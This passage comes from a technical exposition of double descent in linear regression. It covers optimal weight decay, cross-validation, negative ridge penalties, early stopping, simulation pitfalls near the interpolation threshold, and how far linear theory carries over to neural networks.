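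With μ = λ/γ and a_i the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix, the eigenvalue calculation gave the mean squared error along direction i for isotropic features:

(μ²β_i² + σ²a_i/p) / (a_i + μ)².

The second term comes from label noise. Without weight decay it is σ²/(p·a_i), which causes the peak. Weight decay replaces the factor 1/a_i with a_i/(a_i + μ)², which is at most 1/(4μ), reached at a_i = μ. If a_i = 0.0001 and μ = 0.04, the factor drops from 10,000 to 0.06. But the fit then recovers only the fraction a_i/(a_i + μ) of the teacher's weight, losing about 4% where a_i = 1 and almost all of it where a_i = 0.0001.

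To find the best μ, replace β_i² by its average ‖β‖²/p and differentiate. The derivative is

2a_i(μ‖β‖² − σ²) / (p(a_i + μ)³),

which is negative for μ below σ²/‖β‖² and positive above it, whatever a_i is. A single value is therefore best for every direction at once:

μ = σ²/‖β‖², or λ = γσ²/‖β‖².

At this value the error along direction i simplifies to σ²/(p(a_i + μ)). The sum over directions is σ²G, where G is the response function. Written out, this is

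excess error = ½‖β‖² · [1 − α − μ + √((1 − α − μ)² + 4μ)].

Each direction now contributes less than σ²/(p·a_i), the error without weight decay, and never more than ‖β‖²/p, the error from ignoring that direction. The total therefore cannot exceed ‖β‖², and there is no infinite peak. The table uses ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

| α = n/p | Best λ | Excess error, no weight decay | Excess error, best weight decay |
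|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.04 | infinite | 0.18 |
| 1.1 | 0.036 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.037 |

Nearly all the benefit occurs near the threshold. At α = 1 and low noise, the excess error is about σ‖β‖, here 0.2 before a small correction. Advani and colleagues note that no algorithm can do better on average if the inputs, the noise and the teacher's weights are all Gaussian.

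*A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) identified two ways in which weight decay helps. Even a tiny weight decay shrinks to zero any part of the starting weights that lies outside the span of the training inputs, so training ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, wherever it began. A weight decay of the right size also suppresses some of the label noise. Krogh and Hertz had already found the best size for one particular eigenvalue spectrum, and the 1991 paper showed that it is the same for every spectrum.

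Dobriban and Wager proved in 2018 that the result also holds when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, provided the teacher has no preferred direction. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) recount this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*.

Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task in which a neural network learns to pronounce English text. Their network had about 8,400 weights and trained on 400 to 5,000 words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words and, to a lesser extent, the share of wrong phonemes. Changing the penalty from 0.00005 to 0.0001 made almost no difference to the error curves.

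### Choosing λ without knowing the noise

The best λ depends on σ² and ‖β‖², which a learner does not know, but a rough value is often enough. In the example above with n = p, the excess error is 0.18 at the best λ, 0.33 when λ is ten times too small, and 0.32 when it is ten times too large. It rises to 0.99 when λ is 100 times too small and 0.71 when it is 100 times too large.

In practice, people choose λ by cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all examples except one, measures the error on that one, and repeats this for every example. Ridge regression needs only one fit, because dividing an example's training error by 1 − H_ii gives its left-out error (Hy again denotes the training predictions). Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic features, in the large-size limit, the average squared left-out error equals the test error at every λ in any fixed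 range above zero. If the range contains the best λ, choosing λ by cross-validation gives the same limiting test error as knowing the best value.

A common variant, generalised cross-validation, replaces each H_ii by their average. In the large-size limit this multiplies the training error by (1 + G)². Without weight decay and with p below n, 1 + G is n/(n − p), which gives nearly the same estimate as the S_p criterion. Unlike S_p, leave-one-out cross-validation also works beyond the threshold, in a version that Hastie and colleagues derive. With p above n and no weight decay, the left-out error of example i is

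[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]_i / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_ii.

A learner can therefore estimate the test error of a model that fits every training label exactly, using only the training data.

### When more data and more parameters never hurt

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, with the best weight decay, the mean test error never rises when a training example is added. Their theorem holds for isotropic Gaussian features, any finite n and p, and any teacher.

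The proof is short. If g_i are the singular values of X, with zeros added to make p of them, the excess error is the mean of

sum over i of σ² / (g_i² + pσ²/‖β‖²).

Adding a training example adds a row to X, which cannot make any singular value smaller. Since pσ²/‖β‖² does not depend on n, no term in the sum can increase. The same argument holds for any larger weight decay but fails for smaller ones, and with too little weight decay the peak can return.

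Their second theorem compares models of different sizes, each of which receives a random projection of a high-dimensional isotropic input onto fewer dimensions. With the best weight decay for each size, a larger model is never worse on average. The case with 40 training examples and 100 features of equal weight shows this. The last column uses the large-size formula, which is accurate to within about 0.001 here.

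| p | Best λ | Test error, no weight decay | Test error, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 38 | 1.65 | 25.7 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Weight decay hardly improves the largest model but makes every smaller model useful. Without it, the only sensible choices are the model with no features and the model with all of them. When weight decay is tuned, each additional feature lowers the test error.

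This depends on the features being equally useful. In Hastie and colleagues' model with an omitted share of (1 + γ)⁻² and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, successive features carry less of the signal, and the lowest excess error without weight decay is 4.09, at γ ≈ 2.8. With the best weight decay, the lowest excess error is 3.24, at γ ≈ 1, where the error without weight decay is worst. This minimum moves closer to γ = 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. In their latent-space model, where every feature measures the same few hidden variables, the tuned error keeps falling as features are added.

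When the inputs vary by different amounts in different directions, the best λ changes with n and the short proof no longer works. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, and a teacher whose weights were almost entirely on the low-variance half. The error peaked at 15 and at 30 examples without weight decay, but had no peak with the best weight decay. They conjectured that the best weight decay removes the peaks for all Gaussian inputs. According to Patil and colleagues, Patil and Du proved in 2023 that the error with the best weight decay is monotone in p/n for general covariance matrices in the large-size limit. Patil and colleagues extend the proof to test data from a different distribution than the training data.

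More data can still hurt a learner with tuned weight decay when the noise depends on the input. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two features, only one of which is active in each example. With probability 0.98 the active feature is the clean one and the label is 1. With probability 0.02 it is the noisy one and the label is +20 or −20 at random. Even perfect weights leave a test error of 8. With the best weight decay, the test error is below 8.157 after training on one example and above 8.179 after training on two. The clean feature needs little weight decay and the noisy one needs a lot, but two training examples may involve both features, and a single λ then applies to both. The increase in error is very small, but it rules out a theorem that more data never hurts a tuned learner, whatever the distribution.

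### Zero and negative weight decay

The rule λ = γσ²/‖β‖², which assumes that the teacher has no preferred direction, always gives a positive value when labels are noisy. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found real data that contradict this rule. They predicted ten chemical measurements on 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validated error had a clear minimum at a positive λ. With all the genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ they tried, and for four others that λ was nearly as good as the best.

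They reproduced the pattern with simulated data in which all features are slightly positively correlated and have equal weights. One direction then has variance 1 + 0.1p, the others have variance 1, and β lies entirely along the first direction. With 64 examples and a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the best weight decay fell below zero at about 600 features. At 1,000 features it was −150 in their convention, which adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors, or λ ≈ −2.3 in the convention used here.

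When λ is negative, the penalty term decreases as the norm of the weights grows, so the training objective may have no minimum. The formula w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y is still well defined as long as −nλ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

The recipe for unequal features shows why a negative penalty can help. Without weight decay, the 999 weak directions already act as a weight decay of κ ≈ 14.8 on the strong one, whose variance is 101, so the fit recovers 87% of the weight. The test error in the recipe is lowest when the fit recovers slightly more, at κ ≈ 12.2, which corresponds to a penalty of about −150, in agreement with the simulation. The improvement is tiny, from 1.26 to 1.24 with a noise variance of 1, so this example mainly shows that a positive penalty does not help.

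Ullah and Welsh reach the same conclusion for irrelevant features. In Kobak and colleagues' convention, the best explicit penalty is pσ²/‖β‖² minus the weight decay that the irrelevant features already supply, so it is negative when they supply more than pσ²/‖β‖².

Negative penalties are also risky. Kobak and colleagues fitted 2,000 random features of handwritten digits to 64 images. In 80 of the 100 training sets they drew, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100, and the average error for these sets was lowest at a penalty of about −80. In the other 20, the error diverged at some penalty between −100 and 0.

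Several papers identify when the best weight decay λ is negative. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) justifies the effect in the large-size limit. Patil and colleagues show that if the training and test data come from the same distribution, the best λ is never negative for p below n. For p above n, the best λ is negative if β is sufficiently concentrated on the strong directions relative to the noise.

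If the test data differ from the training data, the best λ can be negative even with fewer parameters than examples. In one of their examples, the test teacher is twice as long as the training teacher, so stretching the fitted weights brings them closer to the target. They also tuned ridge regression on handwritten digits after removing some digits from the test set. The best λ went from 1.03 with all digits to 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

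### How fast gradient descent learns each direction

Gradient descent updates the weight along each direction i independently. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance between that weight and its final value by 1 − ηp·a_i. For small steps, the distance after training time t, defined as ηp times the number of steps, is e^(−a_i t) times its initial value. Gradient descent therefore learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

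In 1990, Krogh and Hertz used this to calculate the test error during training on noise-free labels, starting from zero weights. With ‖β‖² = 1 it is the average of e^(−2a_i t) over the Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalue density. The relaxation time, over which the distance left in the slowest direction falls by a factor of e, is one over the smallest nonzero eigenvalue:

1/(√α − 1)².

The relaxation time is 5.8 at α = 2, 420 at α = 1.1 and about 40,000 at α = 1.01. Physicists call such a divergence near a phase transition critical slowing down. At α = 1 there is no smallest eigenvalue to set a time scale, and the error falls as a power of t, about 1/√(2πt). The error takes until about t = 1,600 to reach 0.01, compared with less than 14 at α = 2. Slightly above α = 1, the error follows the power law until t reaches the relaxation time, then falls exponentially.

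Weight decay speeds up the slow directions because it adds μ to every eigenvalue. The relaxation time becomes 1/((√α − 1)² + μ), which is at most 25 for μ = 0.04.

### Stopping before the noise is learned

With noisy labels, the slowest directions are also the ones in which the noise does the most damage. Starting from zero weights, the mean squared error along direction i at time t is

β_i² e^(−2a_i t) + (σ²/(p·a_i)) · (1 − e^(−a_i t))².

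The first term is the signal the student has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. The table gives the sum of both terms over all directions for n = p, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

| Training time t | Unlearned signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

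The error reaches its minimum of 0.186 at t ≈ 15, only slightly above the 0.181 of the best weight decay. At later times the noise term dominates and grows roughly as √t, so without early stopping, the error becomes infinite.

In 1996, Bos and Opper calculated such curves exactly for each training step. In one of their examples, a linear student with 200 inputs learns from 300 examples (α = 1.5). The step size is 0.1, in units where t is the step size times the number of steps. The teacher's output is tanh(5h), where h is the weighted sum of the inputs. The training error falls throughout, while the test error falls and then rises. Their simulations agree closely with the theory.

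Splitting the teacher into a linear part and a remainder, as with yes-or-no labels, gives the size of the effect. For a linear student, this teacher is equivalent to a linear one with squared length 0.62 and noise variance 0.23. The test error starts at 0.84 and would end at 0.68. In between, after roughly 16 steps, it drops to within about 2% of the 0.42 that the best weight decay would give. (Bos and Opper halve the squared error, so their figures are half of these.)

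They also compared two rules for when to stop:

- If training continues until the training error is within a fixed small distance of its minimum, the number of steps diverges near α = 1.
- If training stops as soon as the test error starts to rise, the number of steps increases only slightly there.

Few steps are needed when there are many examples, because all the eigenvalues are then close to α and one step size works well in every direction. Bos and Opper set the step size to one over the largest eigenvalue, which is half the size at which training diverges. After one step, the share of the signal still unlearned is about 5/α. After two steps, it is of order 1/α², which is negligible next to the noise term σ²/(α − 1).

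### Early stopping compared with weight decay

Early stopping and weight decay shrink the weights in similar ways. Along a direction with eigenvalue a, gradient descent recovers the fraction 1 − e^(−at) of the weight by time t, and weight decay recovers a/(a + μ). When a is small, these fractions are close to at and a/μ, so they match if μ = 1/t. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes earlier work that uses this correspondence to bound the test error of gradient descent at time t by that of ridge regression. The match is looser for larger eigenvalues. When at = 3, gradient descent has recovered 95% of the weight and weight decay 75%.

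Advani and colleagues calculated the best time to stop for a single direction:

t = (1/a) · log(1 + a‖β‖²/σ²).

Early stopping would be exactly as good as the best weight decay if training could stop at a different time in each direction. With σ²/‖β‖² = 0.04, the best time is 1.2 for a = 4, 3.3 for a = 1 and 22 for a = 0.01, so stopping all directions at the same time is a compromise. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, Advani and colleagues find that the test error with early stopping is at most 3% higher than with the best weight decay, and the gap is widest near α = 1. The theoretical curves for training and test error agree with their simulations of 300 inputs at α = ½, 1 and 2.

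This near-equality requires small starting weights. Early stopping keeps the weights near their starting values, so the effect of a poor initialization remains, whereas weight decay gradually removes it. For α ≤ 1, Advani and colleagues conclude that learning well requires both small starting weights and early stopping.

The same formulas show why fitting noisy labels exactly takes little extra time. When p exceeds n, the training error eventually decays as e^(−2a₋t), where a₋ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Noise changes the constant in front but not the rate, so the time to reach a given training error grows only logarithmically with the noise variance.

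Overtraining, the rise in test error when training goes on too long, depends on model size. Advani and colleagues tested this by training random features models with ReLU units on 300 examples with noisy labels from a teacher network with 30 hidden units. They varied the student from 1 to 16,326 hidden units and averaged over 50 random draws. Overtraining was worst near 300 hidden units, where the number of trained weights equals the number of examples. After very long training, the best student had about 60 hidden units. With early stopping, the error fell with every increase in size, so the largest student was the best. The best model size therefore depends on whether training is regularised, as it does with weight decay in the linear model.

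### A peak in training time

The test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 1991 paper by Baldi and Chauvin as an early report of this pattern, now called epoch-wise double descent. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) In a linear model, the pattern can arise because the model learns some features faster than others, and each group of features has its own U-shaped error curve.

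Take 100 training examples with noise variance 1 and 55 features that are uncorrelated in the training set:

- 50 fast features have variance 1 and together contribute a signal variance of 0.5.
- 5 slow features have variance 0.01 and together contribute a signal variance of 1.

Measure time so that the weight of a feature with variance s approaches its final value as e^(−st). At time t, a group with signal variance S and k features has an excess error of

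S·e^(−2st) + (k/100)·(1 − e^(−st))².

| Training time t | Fast features | Slow features | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

By t = 0.7 the student has learned much of the fast signal and little of the noise. By t = 4 it has fitted almost all the noise on the fast features but has barely started to learn the slow features. The total error therefore peaks, then falls once the student learns them. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* gives the same explanation for the peak.

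Stopping at the first minimum would miss most of the achievable gain, since the error at t = 0.7 is more than twice the error at t = 300. The peak disappears if both groups of weights reach their lowest error at the same time. Using a step size about 440 times larger for the slow weights would put both minima at t ≈ 0.7, with a total error of 0.30.

This peak is unrelated to the interpolation threshold, since the model has 55 parameters for 100 noisy examples and never fits them exactly. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* mentions a competing explanation, in which the second descent begins when the model's capacity, which grows during training, exceeds the number of examples. In linear regression, different learning speeds are enough to produce the pattern even when capacity stays below the number of examples.

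A linear model with several layers of weights can learn directions in the same order as a one-layer model. Advani and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. For a single output and small starting weights, they reduce training to the one-layer equations, with the learning speed in every direction multiplied by the same factor. This factor is small while the weights are small, so learning starts slowly, but directions with small eigenvalues are still learned last.

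## Checking a formula against simulation

A simulation of linear regression does not need a test set, because the teacher weights β are known and the excess error of any fitted weights w can be computed exactly. This error is ‖w − β‖² for isotropic features and the sum of s_j(w_j − β_j)² for features with unequal variances s_j.

### The procedure

1. Fix n, σ² and ‖β‖². Choose values of p spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from about n/10 to 10n, and add every whole number from n − 10 to n + 10.
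2. For each p, draw a β of the chosen length, an n × p matrix X of independent standard normal numbers and n noise values. Compute the labels y = Xβ + ε.
3. Compute w = X⁺y with a pseudo-inverse routine and record ‖w − β‖².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times with fresh data. Keep the mean and the median.
5. Plot both against the formula, using the ratio p/n that the program actually used.

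Rounding p to an integer matters near the peak. With n = 200, a planned γ of 1.007 gives p = 201.4, which rounds to 201. The actual γ is then 1.005, and the limiting noise term σ²/(γ − 1) rises from 143σ² to 200σ².

Two quick checks catch most programming errors. With no noise and p ≤ n, the error should be zero up to rounding. With p = 1, n = 12 and σ = 1, the average error over many runs should approach σ²/(n − 2) = 0.1.

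A simulation of omitted features draws all D features but fits the model on only p of them. If the features enter in random order, each repetition needs a new random subset, because the formula averages over subsets. Belkin, Hsu and Xu bound how far the signal in a random subset can deviate from its average, p‖β‖²/D. The bound is tight when many features have small weights and loose when a few weights dominate.

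### Why the average does not settle at p = n

For Gaussian features, the whole distribution of the noise term follows from the perpendicular parts in the finite-size derivation. Rotating the rows of X among themselves does not change its distribution, so we can rotate the noise vector ε until all its length falls on a single example. Then X⁺ε is one column of X⁺ multiplied by ‖ε‖, and for p ≥ n

noise term = ‖ε‖²/‖r‖²,

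where ‖r‖² is a sum of p − n + 1 squares of standard normal numbers, independent of ε. The numerator is close to nσ². At p = n the denominator is a single square, z². In about 8% of training sets z lies within 0.1 of zero, and the noise term is then above roughly 100nσ².

Averaging over more simulations does not help. Because 1/z² follows a Lévy distribution, its average over R draws has the same distribution as R times a single draw. An average over 1,000 training sets is therefore typically ten times larger than an average over 100. The median settles, however, at about 2.2nσ². The table gives the noise term for n = 100 in units of σ².

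| p | Mean | Median | Large-size formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | infinite | 219 | infinite |
| 101 | infinite | 72 | 100 |
| 102 | 100 | 42 | 50 |
| 105 | 25 | 19 | 20 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 150 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

The row for p = 101 is the most misleading because the mean is infinite, but the simulated average grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and can appear to have converged. At p = 102 and 103, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so error bars based on the standard deviation are unreliable. Further from the threshold, averaging works normally. With n = 200 and p = 250, the noise term varies by about 23% between training sets, so 100 repetitions give a standard error of about 2%.

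### A peak that is too low

Pseudo-inverse routines treat very small singular values of X as zero, because rounding errors would otherwise dominate them. The fit then ignores the corresponding directions. This flattens the peak, as weight decay does by suppressing the same directions.

If a routine discards every singular value below 1% of the largest, the noise term at p = n in the large-size limit is about 31σ² instead of infinite. This value comes from integrating over the eigenvalue density above the cutoff. A weight decay of λ ≈ 0.00025 would have about the same effect.

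A common default cutoff is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the machine precision. For a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.0003 times the largest. In double precision the default cutoff is 2 × 10⁻¹³ times the largest singular value and does no harm. In single precision it is about 0.00012 times the largest, and the routine drops the smallest singular value in roughly 23% of draws, which are the draws that produce the largest errors.

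The signs of this problem are easy to look for:

- The routine reports a rank below the smaller of n and p.
- The training error is clearly above zero although p ≥ n.
- The peak stops growing when n and p double.

Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps also lowers the peak, since it stops before the slowest directions converge. By Holzmüller's lower bound, the mean noise term at p = n is at least nσ² for any features that give X full rank. A simulated peak well below that value means that the fit contains hidden regularisation or that the features are rank-deficient.

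### Mismatched conventions

Other disagreements come from comparing two correct quantities that differ in definition. They leave recognisable patterns.

| Mistake | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Test error for excess error | A constant gap of σ² |
| Half the squared error for the whole | A constant factor of 2 |
| λ scaled differently | Agreement at λ = 0 only |
| α = n/p read as γ = p/n | A curve mirrored about the threshold |

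The test error exceeds the excess error by σ², a gap that is hard to see near the peak but obvious on the left of the curve. At γ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the excess error is 0.11 and the test error is 1.11. The two are easy to confuse, even within one paper. In the concentration theorem of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the left-hand side is the excess error, ‖β − β̂‖², but the right-hand side includes σ² and so gives the test error.

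For weight decay, the safest habit is to record the number that the program adds to the diagonal of XᵀX. Hastie and colleagues add nλ, Sollich in effect adds pλ, and many software libraries add λ itself. With n = p = 200, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the best λ is 0.04 in the convention of Hastie and colleagues, so the program should add nλ = 8, which gives an excess error of 0.18. If it adds 0.04 instead, the excess error is 1.40. Passing 8 to a routine that multiplies by n again gives 0.82.

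Mistaking α for γ can go unnoticed because the limiting noise term is the same at γ and 1/γ. A simulation with β = 0 would therefore match the mistaken curve as well as the correct one. With ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the mistake is easy to see, since the excess error is 3.5 at γ = 2 and 1 at γ = ½.

### How large the system must be

Sollich answered this question in 1994, partly to counter a suspicion among non-physicists that such results hold only for systems of about 10²³ parts. He wrote the mean error at finite size as the limit plus a correction proportional to 1/p. The size of the correction's coefficient relative to the limit is a critical size, and the limiting formula is accurate when p is much larger than it. For every weight decay and noise level, the critical size is at most

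- 1/(1 − α) for α < 1
- (3α + 1)/[α(α − 1)] for α > 1

It is below 5 when α is less than 0.8 or more than 1.72. The bounds rise closer to the threshold, to 20 at α = 0.95 and 79 at α = 1.05.

A system of the critical size is still far too small for the limiting formula to be accurate. With 20 parameters and 19 examples, α is 0.95 and the true mean is infinite. The formula's relative error is roughly the critical size divided by p, so 5% accuracy at α = 0.95 takes about 400 parameters. With p = 400 and n = 380, the exact noise term is 20σ² and the limiting one is 19σ². Above the threshold α = 1, the bound overestimates the critical size for fits without weight decay. The exact response function gives a critical size of 1/(α − 1), which is 20 at α = 1.05, about a quarter of the bound.

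One can also compare the eigenvalues of XᵀX/p with the Marchenko–Pastur density. Sollich found that the two agree near an eigenvalue a only when p is large compared with a/[(a₊ − a)(a − a₋)], where a₋ and a₊ are the edges of the density. In the middle of the interval this ratio is (1 + α)/(4α), which is below 1 when α is above ⅓, so even small matrices match well there. The ratio diverges at the edges, and finite systems have some eigenvalues outside the limiting interval. When the smallest eigenvalue lies below a₋, gradient descent takes longer than the limiting theory predicts.

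These results concern averages, whereas Belkin, Hsu and Xu also prove a guarantee for a single training set. For p > n and any tolerance δ between 0 and 1, the noise term lies within a factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) of

v · n/(p − n + 1),

where v is the variance of the label noise plus the omitted signal. The theorem gives a similar interval for the lost signal. The probability that both hold approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows at a fixed ratio γ. The denominator has p − n + 1 where the mean has p − n − 1, because rare bad training sets raise the mean without affecting a typical one.

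The guarantee takes effect only for very large systems. At γ = 2 and δ = ½, it allows the noise term to be three times too large or too small. Even so, the stated probability is positive only when n exceeds roughly 10,700, and it reaches 95% at about n = 57,000. The exact distribution is much narrower, since the noise term varies by only about 20% between training sets with 100 examples and 200 parameters.

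Hastie and colleagues' error bound for correlated features is loose in a similar way. It shrinks as n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many examples. They expect the true deviation to shrink as n^(−1/2), and they prove nearly that rate for ridge regression with a fixed positive λ.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Krogh and Hertz derived their 1990 curve for inputs of +1 and −1. Their calculation depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalue density, and they note that it extends easily to any distribution with uncorrelated inputs. Their 1992 paper accordingly allows examples "drawn from some distribution".

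The agreement with Gaussian inputs holds in the large-size limit and can fail badly in small systems. With a single ±1 feature, the sum of squares S always equals n, so the excess error is σ²/n, compared with σ²/(n − 2) for Gaussian inputs, and there is no peak at n = 1. The mean error is finite at every n and p because there are only finitely many ±1 matrices of a given size. Holzmüller's lower bound does not apply because two examples can be identical and X need not have full rank. With two examples and two features, half of all ±1 matrices are singular. With 100 features, the probability that two given examples coincide up to sign is 2⁻⁹⁹, and the difference no longer matters in practice.

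Hastie and colleagues tested their formulas with n = 200 and values of γ from about 0.1 to 10. Most of their simulations use Gaussian features, but one set uses the nonlinear features

φ(h) = a(|h| − b), where h is a random weighted sum of 100 normal inputs.

The constants b ≈ 0.80 and a ≈ 1.66 give φ mean 0 and variance 1. Since φ is symmetric, it is uncorrelated with h. The labels are a linear function of these features plus noise. At γ = 2 there are 400 features, all determined by the same 100 numbers, so they are far from independent. The simulated errors still follow the curve for independent features.

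Hastie and colleagues prove that the limiting error equals the isotropic formula for any φ that has mean 0, variance 1 and no linear part, and that grows no faster than a power of h. This holds for any number of underlying inputs per feature. The proof assumes a teacher with no preferred direction and lets λ go to zero only after the sizes go to infinity. The result depends on the features being almost uncorrelated, which they are because φ has no linear part. It does not cover features such as the ReLU's, for which the curve has a different shape.

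### Fourier series and polynomials

*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* moves further from Gaussian inputs by starting from the D × D discrete Fourier transform matrix, whose entries are complex numbers of equal magnitude in a completely regular pattern. Only the choice of rows and columns is random. Each row is an example, kept with probability n/D, and each column is a feature, kept with probability p/D. The teacher has D weights, whose squared magnitudes sum to 1 on average.

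Belkin, Hsu and Xu had solved the case p > n without noise. The 2026 paper adds the case p < n and label noise. Write a = n/D and b = p/D. Without noise, the limiting error is

- 1 − 2b + b(1 − b)/(a − b) for b < a
- 1 − 2a + a(1 − a)/(b − a) for b > a

The Fourier limit is surprisingly close to the one the Gaussian theorem gives for features in random order and the same ratios. The two limits are identical beyond the threshold, and before it the Fourier error is lower by exactly p/D. For example, when n = D/4, the Fourier error is 1.63 and the Gaussian error is 1.75 at p = D/8, while both are 1.25 at p = D/2.

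The difference arises because the rows are drawn without repetition from a finite set of D perpendicular rows. If the model keeps all D rows, the omitted features cannot disturb the fit, so the Fourier curve has a true first descent when n is more than half of D. With n = 0.9D, the error falls from 1 to 0.6 at p = 0.6D, diverges at p = 0.9D and ends at 0.1.

The paper's simulations use D = 512 and 1,024, n = D/4 and 50 draws for each value of p. The results agree almost perfectly with the paper's finite-size formula, which the researchers evaluated numerically from the eigenvalues of each draw. Two details matter when repeating the test. Some selections of rows and columns are singular. For D = 4, rows 1 and 3 with columns 1 and 3 give four equal entries. The numbers of rows and columns also vary between draws. For D = 512 at the nominal threshold, the difference between them has a standard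 deviation of about 14, so an average there includes models from both sides of the peak.

Trefethen's polynomial fit to tanh(10x) has no randomness, so a single run should reproduce it. The largest error on the interval falls until about degree 20, then climbs to its peak at degree 50. The climb is due to the Runge phenomenon, known since 1901, in which polynomials through evenly spaced points oscillate wildly between them near the ends of the interval. Some polynomials of degree 50 are tiny at all 51 sample points but huge between them. These polynomials are analogous to directions along which the training inputs barely vary.

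Trefethen stresses that rounding errors do not cause the peak of more than 10⁷. The second descent, however, depends on numerical choices. His method sets negligible singular values to zero and measures the solution by the length of its coefficient vector in the Chebyshev basis, which keeps the calculation stable. The fit beyond the peak improved when he penalised the higher degrees more heavily. A different basis or singular-value cutoff should therefore change the curve beyond the peak.

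## What the linear peak says about neural networks

Every formula so far describes a model that is linear in the weights it fits, but a neural network is not linear in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the linear model is valuable because it isolates one mechanism behind the peak. Whether the same mechanism operates in a network depends first on how far training moves the weights.

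### A wide network as linear regression

Take a network with p weights θ and one output f(z; θ) for an input z. Training starts from random weights θ₀ and moves them by β. If the move is small,

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + x·β, where x is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the p weights at θ₀.

The vector x depends on z in a complicated way but does not change during training, so its entries are fixed features. If the initial output is close to zero, the problem reduces to linear regression of the labels on x. Gradient descent then converges to the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖, which is the one closest to the initial weights. Hastie and colleagues use this argument to explain what linear models have to do with neural networks.

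A theorem by Chizat and Bach gives conditions under which, at some scaling of a network's output, gradient descent ends as close as one likes to the linear fit. The network must have more weights than training examples, and multiplying its output by any number s must give the output of another network of the same kind.

A network with a single weight u shows why output scale matters. Let the output be s(u² − 1)x, where s is the scale and u = 1 at the start, and suppose fitting the data requires a slope of 3. With s = 1, the weight has to move to 2, which doubles the derivative of the output with respect to u. With s = 100, the weight moves only to about 1.015 and the derivative changes by 1.5%. The second network therefore stays almost linear in u throughout training, which is known as lazy training.

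The linear approximation is least reliable at the peak. In the linear model, the minimum-norm weights grow without bound as p approaches n, so the weights of a network of fixed scale have to move furthest from their initial values where the linear theory predicts the largest error. Far beyond the threshold, the weights need to move only a short distance, and the approximation is most reliable.

The exact formulas also require features that do not depend on the labels. The noise term is the mean squared length of X⁺η, calculated by treating the features X and the label errors η as independent. If training changes the features, X comes to depend on η, and neither the Gaussian theorem nor Holzmüller's lower bound applies.

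In practice, training usually does change them. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 200 to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 images and the squared error. They compared its predictions with those of the network linearised at its starting weights. Linearising again at every training step and adding up the changes reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude, and with small steps the remaining error was negligible. Even this small network was therefore close to linear within each step, but not over all of training.

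Fixed features also limit what a model can learn. With a random layer of width proportional to the number of inputs, for instance, the nonlinear part of the teacher acts as noise. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reports a related limitation. In its model, a teacher generates most of the labels and the rest are random "facts". The student has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels. With fixed features, stronger regularisation can improve performance on the rule but worsen recall of the facts. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off. Features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced it, an improvement that the linear theory does not capture.

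### A second axis of complexity

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar accept the curves that Belkin and colleagues published but dispute the horizontal axis. They argue that the number of parameters grows in two different ways along it, and that the second descent begins where the second way replaces the first.

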